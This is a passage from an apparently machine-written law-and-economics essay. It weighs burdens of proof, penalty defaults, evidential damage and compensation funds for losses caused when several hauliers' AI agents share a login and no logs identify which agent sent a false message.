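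In practice, a court may not be able to answer the question from a log. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) warns that a record can satisfy a logging duty without supporting the required finding. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) argues that no binding EU rule specifies the content of logs in enough detail. A presumption would therefore have to list what a log must contain, such as every outgoing message and the account that sent it. Otherwise, a haulier could escape liability with a nearly empty file. Yao points out that the company most likely to be liable usually controls the log, and would let courts draw conclusions against a company that had recorded suspiciously little.

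### Which side should have to prove it

In *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, Hay and Spier (1997) treat the burden of proof as a way to save money on evidence. In their model, both sides know what the evidence shows. The party with the burden presents it only if it is favourable, and the other party presents nothing. The court should therefore multiply each side's chance of being right by what it would cost that side to prove it, and give the burden to the side with the lower result.

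Suppose A has a log that would cost D $30,000 to obtain and analyse but that A could explain to a court for $3,000. The chance that A's agent sent the message is a third. The expected cost of proof is then $10,000 if D has the burden (a third of $30,000) and $2,000 if A has it (two-thirds of $3,000), so the burden should be on A.

Hay and Spier think the burden usually belongs on the plaintiff because most people obey the law most of the time. One of the exceptions they list may give D another option. If goods are damaged while someone is keeping them for their owner, courts presume that the keeper was careless, since the owner was not there to see what happened. D might use that presumption against the cold store itself, whose identity is not in doubt.

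Another exception is closer to the case of a missing log. In 1979 Michigan's highest court presumed that a hit-and-run driver had been careless, reasoning that only a careless driver would risk prison by fleeing. A haulier that wipes its agent's log after an accident has behaved a little like that driver, but one that never kept a log may only have wanted to save $5,000.

Hay and Spier assume that the evidence already exists and that both sides can get it cheaply. Under those conditions and a sensible standard of care, they find that the burden of proof does not change how careful people are. They do not claim that this result holds generally, and it clearly fails for the hauliers, who choose beforehand whether there will be any evidence.

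Porat and Stein (1997), in *Liability for Uncertainty*, deal with that choice more directly. They would hold people responsible for "evidential damage", which is harm to someone's ability to prove a case. Stein (2014) gives the example of a neurologist who misdiagnosed a patient, who later died. A correct diagnosis would have removed the uncertainty about what killed the patient, so Stein would make the neurologist prove that the mistake did not cause the death. D could argue that hauliers who share a login and keep no records have likewise damaged its case. But D would first have to persuade a court that the hauliers had a duty to keep records, as the neurologist had a duty to diagnose his patient properly.

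The presumption also resembles what the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner called a "penalty default" in a 1989 article on contracts. A default rule applies when a contract does not mention a point, and it usually matches what most people would have agreed to. Ayres and Gertner argued that the law should sometimes choose a default that one side dislikes, so that this side has to reveal what it knows. In their best-known example, an English case from 1854, a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft for repair, and the court refused to make it pay for the profits the mill lost while idle. A miller who wants that protection must therefore tell the carrier in advance what a delay would cost.

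In the cold store, each haulier could know what its agent did and D could not, so the law can set a default that hauliers dislike and let them escape it by keeping a log. The comparison with penalty defaults also helps explain why equal contributions undermine the incentive to keep one. A penalty default may fail to draw out information if the informed party does better by hiding in a group that everyone treats alike, as a haulier whose agent makes most of the mistakes would if it paid only a third of every loss.

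Some disagree that the burden should fall on the party with the information. *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (Sanchirico, 2008) finds that when a dispute is about how one party behaved, that party has the strongest incentive to behave well if the other party bears the burden. If the presumption is meant to make hauliers supervise their agents better, this finding counts against it. A legislature could follow the finding by leaving D to prove carelessness and making the hauliers prove only whose agent sent the message.

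### Paying from a common fund

*Distributional AI Safety* (2025) suggests treating a group of agents somewhat like a company, which is liable as a whole even if nobody knows which employee was at fault. But the hauliers' agents own nothing, so someone else would have to pay the damages.

For interconnected algorithms, Beckers and Teubner propose a fund modelled on Superfund. A regulator would run it, and companies in the industry would pay in advance according to their market share. After an accident, the regulator could also order the companies best able to fix the problem to slow down or separate their systems. In the hauliers' case, it might simply order separate logins. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2021), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around*, also propose a fund because they think current law cannot assign responsibility for some of the harm AI does.

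Beckers and Teubner's fund would suit the three wrong counts better than the single false message. It pays only if interconnected algorithms together caused the damage by breaching a duty, and no user or network is liable under their other rules. A message that one agent sent on its own would not qualify, so a legislature that wanted to help D when an identity is missing would need a broader fund. Somebody would also still have to investigate whether the algorithms breached a duty. For flash crashes, Beckers and Teubner would have trading firms finance a fund through a small market-access fee. Investors could claim only if algorithms had broken a rule, not after ordinary volatility.

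With the figures above, each haulier would pay a levy of $6,000 a year, plus its share of the cost of running the fund. A flat levy gives a haulier no reason to keep a log, since logging would raise its yearly cost to $11,000. An extra charge of more than $5,000 a year on hauliers without logs would make logging worthwhile.

### Objections to ruling without a log

The most serious objection is that innocent companies will pay. Louis Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* describes the strength of proof a court requires as a choice between two errors, making people pay who should not and letting people go who should pay. If the court dismisses D's claim over the single false message, D bears a $900,000 loss even though it is innocent too. Under equal shares, innocent companies bear $600,000. That total is lower, but a haulier may still pay $300,000 for somebody else's mistake.

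The presumption is easier to defend because an innocent haulier could have protected itself for $5,000 a year, but only if it knew about the rule beforehand. A judge who announces the presumption in D's case punishes the hauliers for not keeping records that nobody had told them to keep. This is a good reason for a legislature to create the presumption and apply it only to later accidents.

Companies may also become too cautious. In *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, Kaplow shows that the risk of mistaken sanctions discourages harmless as well as harmful activity. Suppose an agent saves a small haulier $10,000 a year and can be expected to cause $6,000 in accident losses. The haulier should use the agent, but under the harsh presumption the haulier's cheapest option costs $11,000, so it would give the agent up. Hay and Spier add that a defendant with the burden of proof will pay something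 to avoid the expense of proving its case, which encourages people to bring bad claims.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* accepts slower deployment in exchange for safer systems. That reply is weak here because three logs would cost $15,000 a year, mostly to decide who pays for losses that average $18,000. The calculation ignores any help the logs might give the hauliers in preventing accidents, which would make the expense easier to justify.

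Early rulings can also outlast the reasons for them. A court might divide D's loss equally because no haulier keeps logs, and later courts might follow that ruling even when most hauliers keep them. Within nine years, courts extended the asbestos exception to an employer that had probably not caused the disease. The cases that reach judgment may also be unrepresentative. Marc Galanter argued in 1974 that organisations often in court can settle the cases likely to set a precedent against them and fight the ones they expect to win.

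However, rulings against victims also become hard to change. American courts kept the old pollution rule for decades after Wigmore explained its flaws, and dismissing D's claim for lack of logs would set a precedent of the same kind. A court can reduce this risk by applying its rule only when the record is missing. For example, a presumption that can be rebutted with a log will matter less as more companies keep logs. A rule of equal shares has no such limit unless the court adds one. A legislature can also give its rule an expiry date.

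Finally, some people cannot easily keep a log that a court would trust. *Right to History* (2026) points out that the EU's logging rules are written for a provider who controls the log, but somebody who runs an agent on a home computer is both provider and user. It proposes software that would let such people keep a verifiable record themselves. The EU's expert group allowed for such difficulties in 2019. In the passage Pinsent Masons quotes, the group made the duty to log depend partly on whether logging is technically feasible and whether the information is available in some other way.

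*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the job of keeping records consistent across companies to whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents. The hauliers have no such software, and the closest equivalent to its operator is the operator of the shared channel. If that operator could provide separate logins and store the messages for $5,000 a year, the hauliers would not need to keep three logs for $15,000.
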